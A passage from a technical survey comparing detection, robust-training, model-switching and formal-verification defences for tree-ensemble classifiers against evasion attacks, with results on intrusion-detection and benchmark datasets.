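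This can be explained in two ways. The formula or the threshold rule may contain a slip, and Iceman may actually flag inputs that match the regions where disguised malicious traffic gets a benign label. Or the description may be literally correct, in which case Iceman compares an input labelled benign with the intervals collected around *benign* examples. Disguised malicious traffic would match few of these intervals, score low and fall below the threshold. This version could work too, but it would mainly measure how closely the input resembles ordinary benign traffic, which is closer to outlier detection than to the paper's stated idea. Good detection results are compatible with either version, so they don't show why Iceman works.

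### Sorting alerts

OC-score abstains when it detects a possible attack, whereas Iceman proposes a new label. With only two classes, a successful evasion attack must have switched the label, so Iceman can recover the original by switching it back. Combining the ensemble's label with the detector's output gives four kinds of result.

| Ensemble's label | Does Iceman suspect evasion? | Likely explanation | Alert |
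|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | No | A real attack | Red, top priority |
| Benign | Yes | A real attack in disguise | Red, top priority |
| Malicious | Yes | Benign traffic that looks malicious | Orange, lower priority |
| Benign | No | Benign traffic | None |

The aim is to reduce alert fatigue, which happens when security staff receive more alerts than they can investigate. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested the sorting on two sets of internet traffic and two sets of messages from inside cars. Iceman put 98% to 100% of inputs in the right category. It also identified every false alarm (benign traffic labelled malicious). Three of the datasets had 7,552, 11,520 and 10,800 false alarms, and the fourth had none.

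Most of these false alarms probably came from the simulated attacks. On unaltered test data, the ensembles raised almost no false alarms on three of the datasets and mislabelled 7% of benign traffic on the fourth. The experiment therefore shows that Iceman can recognise false alarms that an attacker has planted, perhaps to overwhelm the staff. It provides much less evidence that Iceman can recognise the ordinary false alarms that cause most alert fatigue.

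The sorting can also wrongly lower an alert's priority. If the ensemble correctly labels an attack malicious but Iceman wrongly flags it as evasion, the alert drops from red to orange. Without Iceman, the staff would have received it at full priority.

### Maverick: replacing the search with a neural network

OC-score compares each input with the whole reference set, which is too slow for a car's internal network, where messages arrive in quick succession. Standard programs for approximate nearest-neighbour search were faster but flagged too many normal messages as adversarial. *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) introduces Maverick, which replaces the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input.

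Maverick trains its autoencoder only on the reference set, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the output configurations of correctly classified examples. At prediction time, it reconstructs the configuration that the ensemble produces for a new input. The reconstruction error should be large for an unusual combination of leaves, so Maverick flags inputs with a large error.

It measures this error with a clipped distance. For a configuration u, a reconstruction v and an ensemble of n trees, the formula simplifies to

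error(u, v) = (1/√n) · Σ min(|uᵢ − vᵢ|, 1).

Because of the clipping, each tree adds at most 1 to the sum, however far apart the leaf numbers are. If u and v both contain only whole leaf numbers, each tree adds 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so the sum is the Hamming distance that OC-score uses. The error is then that distance divided by √n.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that Maverick is mathematically equivalent to OC-score, but their proof only covers comparing a new configuration with the nearest stored configuration. Maverick instead compares it with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which isn't a member of the reference set and needn't consist of whole numbers.

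OC-score and Maverick can disagree, as the earlier five-tree example shows. The configuration (1,8,9,3,7) had an OC-score of 3, so the clipped distance to its nearest match is 3/√5, or about 1.34. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs it as (1, 7.6, 8.8, 3, 6.9). The error is only 0.7/√5, or about 0.31, and Maverick might let the input through. Conversely, a rare configuration in the reference set has an OC-score of 0, but the autoencoder may have been trained on too few examples of it to reproduce it. The autoencoder also treats leaf 4 as close to leaf 5 and far from leaf 8, although leaf numbers are only labels.

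OC-score and Maverick also differ in their reference sets. OC-score searches only examples of the predicted class, so that an attack can't match examples from its original class, while Maverick trains one autoencoder on both classes together.

The proof also assumes that every normal input is closer to the reference set than every adversarial one. Devos and colleagues proved a result only about average distances, and under further assumptions. If the proof's assumption held, OC-score would always separate the two groups perfectly, with a ROC AUC of 1. Its ROC AUC was 0.90 on the Higgs dataset with XGBoost, so the assumption failed for at least a tenth of the pairs of normal and adversarial inputs.

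Maverick may still detect attacks well, but the evidence has to come from experiments. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested it on messages from a 2019 Ford and a 2021 Genesis G80. A random forest classified the Ford's messages and an XGBoost model classified the Genesis's, each with 254 trees. The simulated attacker couldn't see the deployed model, so it trained a substitute on separate data and used VoTE to find alterations that fooled the substitute. For most types of attack, the attacker could change only the data in a message, because changing the identifier would have defeated the attack's purpose. The tests used equal numbers of normal and adversarial messages.

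| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy | Normal messages flagged as adversarial | Adversarial messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | OC-score | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ford | Maverick | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Genesis | OC-score | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Genesis | Maverick | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

These are averages over five rounds. In its worst round on the Genesis data, Maverick flagged 0.3% of normal messages and missed 0.2% of adversarial ones. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute these errors to stopping the autoencoder's training slightly too early. They also varied the share of adversarial messages from 0% to 10% and report that performance stayed about the same.

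Maverick clearly matches OC-score on this data, but the data may be too easy to reveal a difference. The ensembles classified the unaltered messages perfectly, and both detectors score almost 1.000, which leaves little room for one to outperform the other. Harder datasets on which OC-score makes more mistakes, such as Higgs or California housing, would allow a closer comparison.

### Recovering the original attack

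Maverick also predicts what kind of malicious message the attacker started from. It has a small autoencoder for each known type of attack, such as spoofing (imitating another component) or flooding the network with messages. When Maverick flags a message, each autoencoder reconstructs it, and the one with the smallest error gives the predicted type.

The method can predict an altered message's original type because the message still resembles that type, which is also why outlier detectors struggle with evasion attacks. The predictions were 93.3% accurate on the Ford data and 100% on the Genesis data, with every type weighted equally. Comparing the message with typical examples of the predicted type can then show which features the attacker changed. However, the method can only choose among known types, so it would mislabel a new kind of attack as a known one.

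Braun, Cohen and Rokach (2025), in *Adversarial evasion attacks detection for tree-based ensembles*, also add learning to a detector without changing the ensemble. Their method uses the structure of the trees to learn a new representation of each input that makes normal and adversarial inputs easier to tell apart. They report significantly better detection than existing methods, and than detectors that use the original features. The advantage over the original features fits the results for OC-score, which suggested that the trees can be used to detect attacks that are hard to detect from the features. A detector that learns from adversarial examples may recognise only the kinds it has seen. OC-score and Maverick's evasion detector avoid this risk by learning only from normal inputs.

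### Randomising the path through a tree

A system can also respond to attacks without detecting them. *Tree Test Time Simulation* (*TTTS*, 2024) adds randomness to the path an input takes through a trained decision tree, without changing the tree itself. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, running the input through the tree many times and combining the results. An attack usually depends on the input following one exact path, so the randomness may lead some of the runs to a leaf with the right label.

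Across 50 datasets, TTTS raised the tree's ROC AUC from 0.714 to 0.773 without an attack and from 0.337 to 0.680 under white-box attacks. This AUC measures the tree's predictions, not attack detection. Defences don't usually improve performance without an attack. The improvement may come from averaging, which is also why forests tend to be more accurate than single trees, so an ensemble might gain less. TTTS labels every input but doesn't alert the operator to an attack.

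### Switching to another model

A defender who has noticed an attack can also replace the model. Retraining takes time, but many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and together they are called the Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen et al., 2026) proposes keeping this set in reserve and switching to another member when attackers find a weakness in the deployed model. A model belongs to the set if its objective, which combines its error with a penalty for complexity, is within a small tolerance of the best possible. The tolerance typically corresponds to a loss of 1% to 3% in accuracy.

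Suppose one tree detects payment fraud mainly from the purchase amount, and another does so about equally well from the distance to the customer's home. A fraudster who evades the first tree by making smaller purchases is still far from the customer's home, so switching to the second tree defeats the attack. Switching to a tree with a slightly different threshold for the amount probably wouldn't work.

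Hsu and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let g be the deployed tree and f its replacement. On a set of inputs altered to fool g, let L(g) and L(f) be the two error rates and H(f, g) the share of inputs that the trees label differently. Then

|L(f) − L(g)| ≤ H(f, g).

If g is wrong on 80% of the altered inputs and f disagrees with it on only 10%, f must be wrong on at least 70%. Therefore f must disagree with g to avoid its errors, but disagreement helps only on the inputs that g gets wrong.

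A defender can't measure disagreement on attacked inputs before seeing the attack, so Hsu and colleagues used disagreement on clean data as a substitute. They searched for input changes that made the best tree predict wrongly, then tested the other trees in the Rashomon set on the altered inputs. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data tended to be more accurate under this attack.

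This substitute has limits when the trees are very accurate. With two classes, one of the trees must be wrong wherever they disagree, so two trees that are each 98% accurate can disagree on at most 4% of clean inputs. They might still disagree on most attacked inputs, as the fraud trees do, but a defender who looked only at their predictions on clean inputs could easily miss this.

A diverse set of models also reveals more about the training data. Hsu and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 training examples from up to 200 trees, and the reconstructions were more accurate when the trees differed more. They suggest keeping the set private or disclosing only a few of its models. Each switch may still give attackers another model to study, particularly if they can query it.

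They also prove that if K of the n training examples change, every model in the old set is also in the new one once the tolerance is raised by 2K/n. In their tests, over 80% of the models remained in the set after 6% of the data changed. A defender could therefore keep using the same set for some time without searching for new models.

Hsu and colleagues call this "reactive robustness". The term fits the older security sense of "reactive", because the defender waits for an attack, but not the sense used for OC-score, because the model that issues the labels changes. The defender also needs a way to notice the attack, such as an audit, a complaint or a detector, and attacks that succeed before the defender notices still cause harm.

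The experiments on trees switched between single, small trees, so they don't show how well switching would protect a large ensemble. Diversity alone isn't enough, because an ordinary random forest already contains many different trees, yet its adversarial accuracy was zero in the image tests with GROOT. The attacker in those tests could find a change that fooled the whole forest, whereas Hsu and colleagues mainly tested attacks aimed at one tree. They argue that attacking several diverse models at once takes a lot of computing and that a change that fools them all may not exist. They also report that switching between trees remained feasible against attacks on several of them.

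### What each method has to know

The methods differ in how much they assume about the attacker, as well as in what the defender has to prepare.

| Method | What it stores | What the defender trains | What the defender needs to know about attacks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | Configurations of correctly classified training examples | Nothing extra | Nothing, except to tune the threshold | Abstain |
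| Iceman | Intervals and a weight for each feature | Nothing extra | The attacker's budget | Reverse the label and rank the alert |
| Maverick | Autoencoders | One autoencoder for detection and one per attack type | The known attack types, only to name the original attack | Flag the input and name the likely original attack |
| TTTS | The original tree | Nothing extra | Nothing | Combine several random paths |
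| Model switching | Many trees of similar accuracy | All of those trees | That an attack has occurred | Replace the model |

Iceman has the same weakness as GROOT in that it depends on a budget the defender chooses in advance. If attackers make larger changes, their inputs may fall outside the intervals that Iceman collected, and the defender has to run VoTE again with a larger budget. OC-score and Maverick don't need a budget because they model normal behaviour. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned the thresholds of both Iceman and OC-score on examples of attacks, and Iceman's best values ranged from 0.024 to 0.4997 across the four datasets.

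## Experiments that test both kinds of defence

Vos and Verwer compared GROOT with other training methods, and Devos and colleagues compared OC-score with other detectors. Choosing between hardening an ensemble and monitoring it requires testing both kinds of defence on the same data, which neither comparison did. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani did so in 2024 by comparing Iceman with GROOT and OC-score. A year earlier, Devos and colleagues had combined the two kinds of defence by running OC-score on GROOT forests.

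### GROOT, OC-score and Iceman on the same data

The 2024 comparison used four intrusion-detection datasets. One records denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, and another covers traffic from internet-connected devices. The other two contain messages from inside a 2010 Hyundai Sonata and a 2019 Ford. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani trained an ordinary ensemble on 60% of each dataset. They used VoTE and Veritas to alter inputs, within a small limit, so that this ensemble mislabelled them. Each test set mixed the altered inputs with an equal number of ordinary ones.

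A GROOT forest trained for the same budget took the place of the ordinary ensemble, while OC-score and Iceman protected the ordinary ensemble itself.

The researchers ranked the defences by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the predicted labels match the true ones. Let TP and TN be the numbers of malicious and benign inputs with the right label, FP the number of benign inputs labelled malicious, and FN the number of malicious inputs labelled benign. Then

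MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The MCC is 1 if every label is right, 0 if the labels are no better than chance and −1 if every label is wrong. A model that gives everything the label of the larger class can have a high accuracy but not a high MCC.

| Data | Ordinary ensemble | Budget | Altered inputs | GROOT | OC-score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | XGBoost, 50 trees | 0.0001 | about 7,000 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
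| Connected devices | XGBoost, 25 trees | 0.001 | about 23,000 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Hyundai | Random forest, 50 trees | 0.00015 | about 20,000 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ford | Random forest, 25 trees | 0.005 | about 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Iceman had the best or joint-best score on every dataset. OC-score was close behind on the connected-device and Hyundai datasets but did badly on the other two. GROOT had a perfect score on the denial-of-service dataset and the lowest score on the others.

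### Why GROOT failed on the Ford data

On the Ford data, GROOT correctly labelled 94% of malicious messages but only 11% of benign ones. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used Veritas to investigate and found that a larger share of malicious than benign messages lay close to the decision boundary. GROOT's splitting rule assumes that an attacker can push such messages across the boundary. They believe that GROOT therefore enlarged the regions it labels malicious until they included benign traffic.

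The explanation is plausible, but they report no test of it, such as retraining GROOT with a smaller budget. The failure also seems to have little to do with evasion. The ordinary forest raised no false alarms on the Ford test set, so none of the benign messages can have been altered to look malicious. GROOT mislabelled 89% of these unaltered messages. A defender who checked the GROOT forest on clean data would have noticed this before deploying it.

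### What the reported rates measure

The paper's true-positive and false-positive rates are easy to misread as rates of detecting adversarial examples. Half of each test set was adversarial, so if "positive" meant "adversarial", half of the inputs would be positive. The figures don't fit this. On the denial-of-service data, OC-score had an accuracy of 0.50, a true-positive rate of 1.00 and a true-negative rate of 0.33. If p is the share of positives, then

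0.50 = 1.00·p + 0.33·(1 − p),

which makes p about 0.25. The same calculation gives about 0.75 for the Ford data. The positive class must therefore be malicious traffic, and the rates describe the final labels.

This matters for OC-score, which abstains instead of giving a new label. To score it this way, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani presumably reversed the ensemble's label whenever OC-score flagged an input, as Iceman does. A false flag then makes a correct label wrong, whereas in the original design it would send the input to a person.

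Judging by its rates, OC-score seems to have detected almost none of the attacks on the denial-of-service data. The ordinary ensemble raised 7,552 false alarms on this data, roughly the number of altered inputs, so nearly all the attacks seem to have made benign traffic look malicious. Out of every 100 test inputs, about 50 would then be altered benign traffic, 25 unaltered benign traffic and 25 unaltered malicious traffic. An undefended ensemble would get all the unaltered inputs right and all the altered ones wrong, which gives exactly the figures for OC-score: an accuracy of 0.50, a true-positive rate of 1.00, a true-negative rate of 25/75 = 0.33 and an MCC of 0.33.

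By similar arithmetic, an undefended forest would have had an MCC of about 0.33 on the Ford data. GROOT (0.09) and OC-score (0.21) both had lower MCCs, although their accuracies of 0.74 and 0.56 were higher than the undefended forest's 0.50.

OC-score's poor result on the Ford data doesn't seem to come from the data. When Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used the same dataset to test Maverick in 2025, OC-score's MCC was 1.000. Their forest had 254 trees instead of 25, and the attacker built its attacks on a substitute model instead of the deployed one. Either change could have helped, since a small ensemble allows few possible scores and attacks built on a substitute may have been easier to detect.

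The 2025 paper describes GROOT and several other defences as superseded by OC-score, but it doesn't test GROOT. The 2024 results don't support such a strong claim, since GROOT easily beat OC-score on the denial-of-service data.

### What the comparison can't settle

The attacks targeted the ordinary ensemble, not GROOT. A GROOT forest has different thresholds, so a tiny change that crosses a threshold in the ordinary ensemble may cross none in the GROOT forest. GROOT could have resisted many of these attacks just because it is a different model. Zaro found that attacks transferred from a substitute model were much weaker than attacks on the target. The MCCs are therefore weak evidence of GROOT's adversarial accuracy, which depends on the worst change an attacker could make against GROOT.

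Hardening can also change which attacks work, which is another reason to attack the hardened model afresh. ZOO hardly worked on the original XGBoost model in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments, but it worked slightly better after they retrained the model on Square Attack, with average accuracy under ZOO falling from 0.977 to 0.928.

The detectors had an easier test in a different respect, because the attacks targeted the ensemble the detectors protected but were not designed to avoid detection. OC-score and Iceman also had tuned thresholds. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani trained GROOT with the attacker's exact budget, but describe no similar tuning for it.

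The researchers were testing their own tool, Iceman, and the set-up suited it. VoTE, which finds Iceman's counterexample regions, also generated some of the attacks. Iceman drew on 90% of each dataset, while OC-score's reference set normally comes from the 60% used for training. None of this is improper, and Devos and colleagues also tested their own method in 2023. But an attacker with a different budget might have been harder for Iceman to defend against.

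Another problem is that the Hyundai budget of 0.00015 is too small to change a byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so on a scale from 0 to 1 its smallest possible change is about 0.004. Real messages could contain these changes only if the attacks altered something more finely graded, such as the timing of messages.

The comparison shows that a detector can restore nearly all the right labels when it faces the kind of attack it was prepared for, and that robust training can ruin a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. It doesn't show that reactive defences are better than proactive ones, because GROOT's worst result came from errors on clean traffic and OC-score's results depended heavily on the set-up.

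### OC-score on GROOT forests

A defender can use both kinds of defence together. In 2023, Devos and colleagues ran all five of their detectors on GROOT forests as well as on XGBoost and ordinary random forests. They generated new attacks for each ensemble using the same four methods. The table gives ROC AUC, with adversarial examples as the positive class.

| Dataset | OC-score, ordinary forest | OC-score, GROOT | Ambiguity, GROOT | Local outlier factor, GROOT |
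|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Electricity | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Covtype | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Higgs | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten 2s and 4s | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Pullovers and coats | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Webspam | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

OC-score still works well on GROOT forests, with values from 0.85 to 0.99, and no other detector beats it on any dataset. But its lead is often smaller than on ordinary ensembles. On covtype, it is only 0.01 ahead of local outlier factor, which looks for inputs in unusually sparse regions.

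Local outlier factor detects attacks on GROOT forests better because the attacker has to move the input further to change the predicted label. GROOT's splits leave few examples close to a threshold, so small changes are less likely to work. An input moved far enough from the real data becomes an ordinary outlier.

The sizes of the attacks support this explanation. In their 2022 preprint, Devos and colleagues measured the smallest change that would fool each ensemble, on features scaled from 0 to 1. The next table shows the median change alongside the 2023 ROC AUC of local outlier factor for the six datasets in both studies. The ensembles' settings differed somewhat between the two years, so the comparison is only approximate.

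| Dataset | XGBoost: change, AUC | Random forest: change, AUC | GROOT: change, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 0.014, 0.65 | 0.08, 0.81 | 0.5, 0.84 |
| Higgs | 0.0051, 0.54 | 0.012, 0.60 | 0.16, 0.81 |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.017, 0.73 | 0.036, 0.76 | 0.32, 0.89 |
| Handwritten 2s and 4s | 0.032, 0.61 | 0.0098, 0.61 | 0.4, 0.69 |
| Pullovers and coats | 0.016, 0.60 | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.018, 0.71 |
| Webspam | 0.0014, 0.53 | 0.0041, 0.59 | 0.083, 0.90 |

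On webspam, fooling GROOT takes a change about 20 times as large as fooling an ordinary forest does, and local outlier factor rises from 0.59 to 0.90. The pullovers and coats are an odd exception, because a median change of 0.018 was enough to fool GROOT even though it was trained for a budget of 0.4.

The improvement is clearest for high-confidence attacks. Averaged over the datasets, local outlier factor's ROC AUC against these attacks was 0.69 on XGBoost and 0.90 on GROOT, while OC-score's was 0.97 on XGBoost and 0.93 on GROOT. Against low-confidence attacks on GROOT, ambiguity reached 0.98 and OC-score 0.93. A defender with a GROOT forest might therefore get protection similar to OC-score's from two older detectors, one for each kind of attack, though Devos and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

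These figures don't show how much a detector adds to a GROOT forest. ROC AUC is calculated only on attacks that succeed, so it leaves out the attacks GROOT resists. Many of the successful attacks were also larger than those GROOT was trained to resist. In the 2022 tests, GROOT's training budget on Higgs was 0.04, but the median smallest successful change was 0.16. Devos and colleagues then allowed attacks of up to two and five times that median. An attacker limited to 0.04 could not make most of these attacks, so OC-score would have little to detect.

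ROC AUC also does not count mistakes on clean inputs. The GROOT forests of 2022 were less accurate than ordinary random forests on all eight datasets, by 1 to 14 percentage points. On ijcnn1, GROOT's accuracy was 91%, but 90% of examples belong to one class, so GROOT may look robust there partly because it nearly always predicts that class.

### A measure that covers both

More recent experiments mostly test only one kind of defence. In 2025, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared only detectors. In 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev tested retraining without a detector, and Zaro tested ensembles with no defence at all. Zaro's exact search found only 55 successful evasions across all runs, so under some threat models neither kind of defence can improve much on an undefended ensemble. A comparison of defences should therefore include the undefended ensemble too.

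Research on neural networks offers a measure that suits both kinds. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines it for a system f that can either give a label or reject the input, written ⊥. The system fails on an input x with true label y if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̃) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̃ within ε of x.

A system's robust risk with detection is the share of inputs on which it fails. Rejecting an altered input is acceptable, but rejecting the clean original counts as a failure, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything. For a system that never rejects inputs, such as a GROOT forest, the measure is 1 minus adversarial accuracy.

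It helps to report failures on clean inputs and on attacked inputs separately, because adding them together can hide a bad trade-off. *GAT* (2019), a paper on training detectors, counts the clean inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, and the attacked inputs that it accepts and mislabels. A fair test would fix the total rate of errors and rejections on clean inputs, then compare the share of attacked inputs that each defence accepts and mislabels.

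Adjusting OC-score's threshold and GROOT's training budget can bring both defences to the same error rate on clean inputs, since a larger training budget usually lowers GROOT's clean accuracy. In the invented figures below, each system mislabels or flags 5% of clean inputs.

| System | Clean inputs mislabelled | Clean inputs wrongly flagged | Attacked inputs mislabelled | Share of those flagged | Attacked inputs that get through |
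|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 5% | – | 30% | – | 30% |
| Ordinary forest with detector | 2% | 3% | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| GROOT with smaller budget, plus detector | 3% | 2% | 40% | 70% | 12% |

The detector catches a smaller share of the successful attacks on GROOT than on the ordinary forest, as a lower ROC AUC would suggest, but GROOT with the detector still lets the fewest attacks through. Published results for tree ensembles don't allow this calculation, because their detection figures and adversarial accuracies come from different attacks and budgets.

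*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains neural networks to give low-confidence predictions on altered images. It sets the rejection threshold using only clean inputs, so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it labels correctly. The paper avoids ROC AUC because that measure also averages over thresholds that no defender would use, since they would reject far too many ordinary inputs.

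The same paper shows why a test should take the worst attack on each input instead of averaging over attacks. On photographs of house numbers, its method had an error rate of 23.6% under the most damaging single attack, but 39.1% when the attacker could use whichever attack worked best on each photograph. The corresponding rates for ordinary adversarial training were 52.1% and 56.0%. Different attacks got past the rejection rule on different images, so testing with only one attack would have greatly overstated the advantage of rejecting inputs. The main OC-score results average over four attacks and could hide a similar weakness.

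Tramèr also proves that any system that achieves a given robust risk with detection at budget ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and whose robust risk at ε/2 is no higher. This result helps in judging whether a detector's reported performance is believable. To label an input that the detector rejects, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and copies that label. If an attacker has moved the original input by at most ε/2, the original is within the search range, and a robust detector accepts it. Any other accepted input that the search finds is at most ε from the original, so a robust detector must label it correctly too.

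The search may be far too slow to use, but the result holds for any model and any distance measure, including tree ensembles under L-infinity. When Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors for neural networks, the reported results for 12 of them implied that classifiers existed that were far more robust than any then known. Later attacks had completely broken many such detectors. The check can't be applied to OC-score because its results are reported as ROC AUC, which isn't an error rate at a stated budget.

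The measure has its own weakness, because it does not penalise any rejection of an altered input. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that a system can therefore score well by rejecting inputs with tiny changes that it could easily have labelled. In their tests, the confidence-calibrated method rejected only 1.82% of clean handwritten digits. But for 99.30% of the digits, some change of no more than 0.02 made it reject the image, although changes of up to 0.4 were allowed. An attacker could use such changes to overwhelm the people who review rejected inputs.

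Chen, Raghuram and colleagues therefore suggest plotting a curve over values of α from 0 to 1. A wrong label always counts as an error, but a rejection counts as one only if the change to the input is no larger than αε. At α = 0, this is Tramèr's measure. At α = 1, every rejection is an error, so the system has to label all altered inputs correctly.

A GROOT forest without a detector has a flat curve because it never rejects anything. For an ordinary forest with OC-score, the error never falls as α increases, and at α = 1 it is at least as high as for the same forest without a detector. If the OC-score curve starts below GROOT's and ends above it, the better choice depends on how much it costs to have someone review an input that has barely changed.

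## What each defence guarantees against an attacker who knows it

Unlike the results in the last section, a proof of robustness doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers ran. If an exact verifier shows that no change within the budget alters an ensemble's correct label for an input, no attack within that budget can succeed on that input, even if the attacker knows every threshold and leaf value. An exact verifier can check any tree ensemble, hardened or not, given enough computing time. Robust training such as GROOT's makes more inputs pass the check, but doesn't provide the guarantee without it.

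The evidence for detectors such as OC-score consists instead of detection rates on particular attacks, and an attacker who knows about the detector can choose other attacks.

### How a verifier rules out every attack

The permitted changes to an input form a box with far too many points to test one by one, so a verifier treats the box as a whole. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes how VoTE, the verifier that Iceman later used, does this. VoTE finds the smallest leaf value that inputs in the box could reach in each tree and adds these values up, then does the same with the largest. The ensemble's output must lie between the two sums, so if both are on the same side of the cut-off, every input in the box gets the same label. Otherwise, VoTE picks a tree, cuts the box into one piece for each leaf of that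 tree, and repeats the calculation on each piece.

In the two-tree example from the start of the report, take an input at A = 3.4 with a budget of 0.5. The first tree can give −1 or +1, and the second can give only +0.8. The possible sums, −0.2 and +1.8, have opposite signs, so VoTE can't yet determine whether the label can change. Cutting the box at A = 3 shows that it can, because every point in the box below 3 has an output of −0.2 and therefore the wrong label.

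Each calculation takes little computation, but the number of pieces can multiply with every tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured how long it took to check 10,500 images of handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by one grey level out of 256.

| Trees | Boosted, depth 5 | Forest, depth 5 | Boosted, depth 10 | Forest, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70 s | 7 s | 293 s | 12 s |
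| 50 | 316 s | 851 s | 6.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 75 | 3.7 hours | did not finish | did not finish | did not finish |

Doubling the deeper forest from 25 to 50 trees made verification more than 600 times slower. Verification time also varies greatly between inputs, and in one of the slower runs a single image took 34% of the total. Later verifiers still time out on some inputs, so they give only a range for the ensemble's adversarial accuracy.

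Verification can also go wrong when there are more than two classes. To check whether an attacker could force a particular wrong label, say class 0, existing verifiers compared class 0 with each other class separately. They treated the attack as possible if class 0 could win every comparison, even on different inputs. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) use a small three-class forest in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* to show why this fails. For a person aged 32 with a BMI of 20, the scores for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 15, 6 and 18 at a height of 175 cm, and 16, 20 and 8 at 201 cm. Class 0 beats class 1 at the first height and class 2 at the second, but no input makes it beat both. Devos and colleagues found that the pairwise method gave wrong answers 7% to 30% of the time on benchmark datasets, and they extended Veritas to compare all the classes at once. The two-class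 results in earlier sections don't have this problem.

### Ensembles built for quick verification

Forests are hard to verify because attacks on different trees can conflict. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) remove this difficulty by restricting which forests the training program can produce. In their "large-spread" ensembles, any two trees that test the same feature must use thresholds more than 2ε apart. An attacker can move a feature only within a range 2ε wide, so the change can cross thresholds in at most one tree, and attacks on different trees never conflict.

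Suppose three trees test the same feature at 10, 12 and 17, and the attacker's budget is 2. The attacker can move a value of 11 either below 10 or above 12, so the trees with those thresholds can't both belong to a large-spread forest. The trees with thresholds at 12 and 17 can, because no value is within 2 of both.

The verifier can therefore check each tree separately and combine the results. If 101 trees vote on the label, an L-infinity attack exists exactly when the attacker can fool at least 51 of them when each is attacked separately. The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the forest.

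Ordinary training doesn't produce such forests. In their datasets, Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from an ordinary random forest broke the rule, apparently because trees reuse the same thresholds on important features. Their program trains more trees than it needs and repeatedly adds the one that conflicts least with those already chosen. After each addition, it moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discards the new tree if conflicts remain.

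The table shows results for forests of 101 trees at the largest budget tested on each dataset. A range means that the verifier for ordinary forests left some inputs undecided.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary: clean, adversarial | Large-spread: clean, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.015 | 99%, 62–72% | 99%, 94% |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96%, 50–52% | 92%, 89% |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 98%, 78% | 88%, 88% |
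| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94%, 81% | 85%, 82% |

The restriction does not reduce clean accuracy on the digits, but it lowers it by ten percentage points on the malware. On webspam it lowers clean accuracy by nine points and raises adversarial accuracy by only one, so the main benefit there is faster verification.

Verifying a large-spread forest can be much faster than verifying an ordinary one. The verifier for large-spread forests checked all the digit test images in 129 seconds. SILVA, an existing verifier, took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided. Allowing it ten minutes per image still left 166 undecided.

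*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosting. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use nearby thresholds on the same feature. Under L-infinity, the boosted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary ones on all three datasets tested, probably because each new tree can compensate for the weaknesses of earlier ones. Under L0 or L1, the restriction lowered accuracy by up to three percentage points. In one test, checking 500 clothing images took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for SILVA on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. But on the digits, SILVA was at least as fast.

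Verifying large-spread boosted ensembles is still NP-hard under L0 and L1. The attacker has a fixed total perturbation to divide among the trees, and each change uses a different amount of it and has a different effect on the output. This is a knapsack problem, which a standard algorithm solves quickly enough in practice. Under L-infinity the trees have no shared total, so the attacker takes the worst reachable leaf in each one.

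All these tests used at least 254 features and L-infinity budgets of at most 0.03. With larger budgets, few trees could test the same feature. If features range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 allows at most five. A dataset with eight features, such as California housing, would then allow no more than 40 trees, each testing only one feature. At the budget of 0.4 used in GROOT's image tests, only two trees could share a pixel. Large-spread ensembles therefore suit data with many features and an attacker who can make only small changes.

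### Counting weak regions across the whole input space

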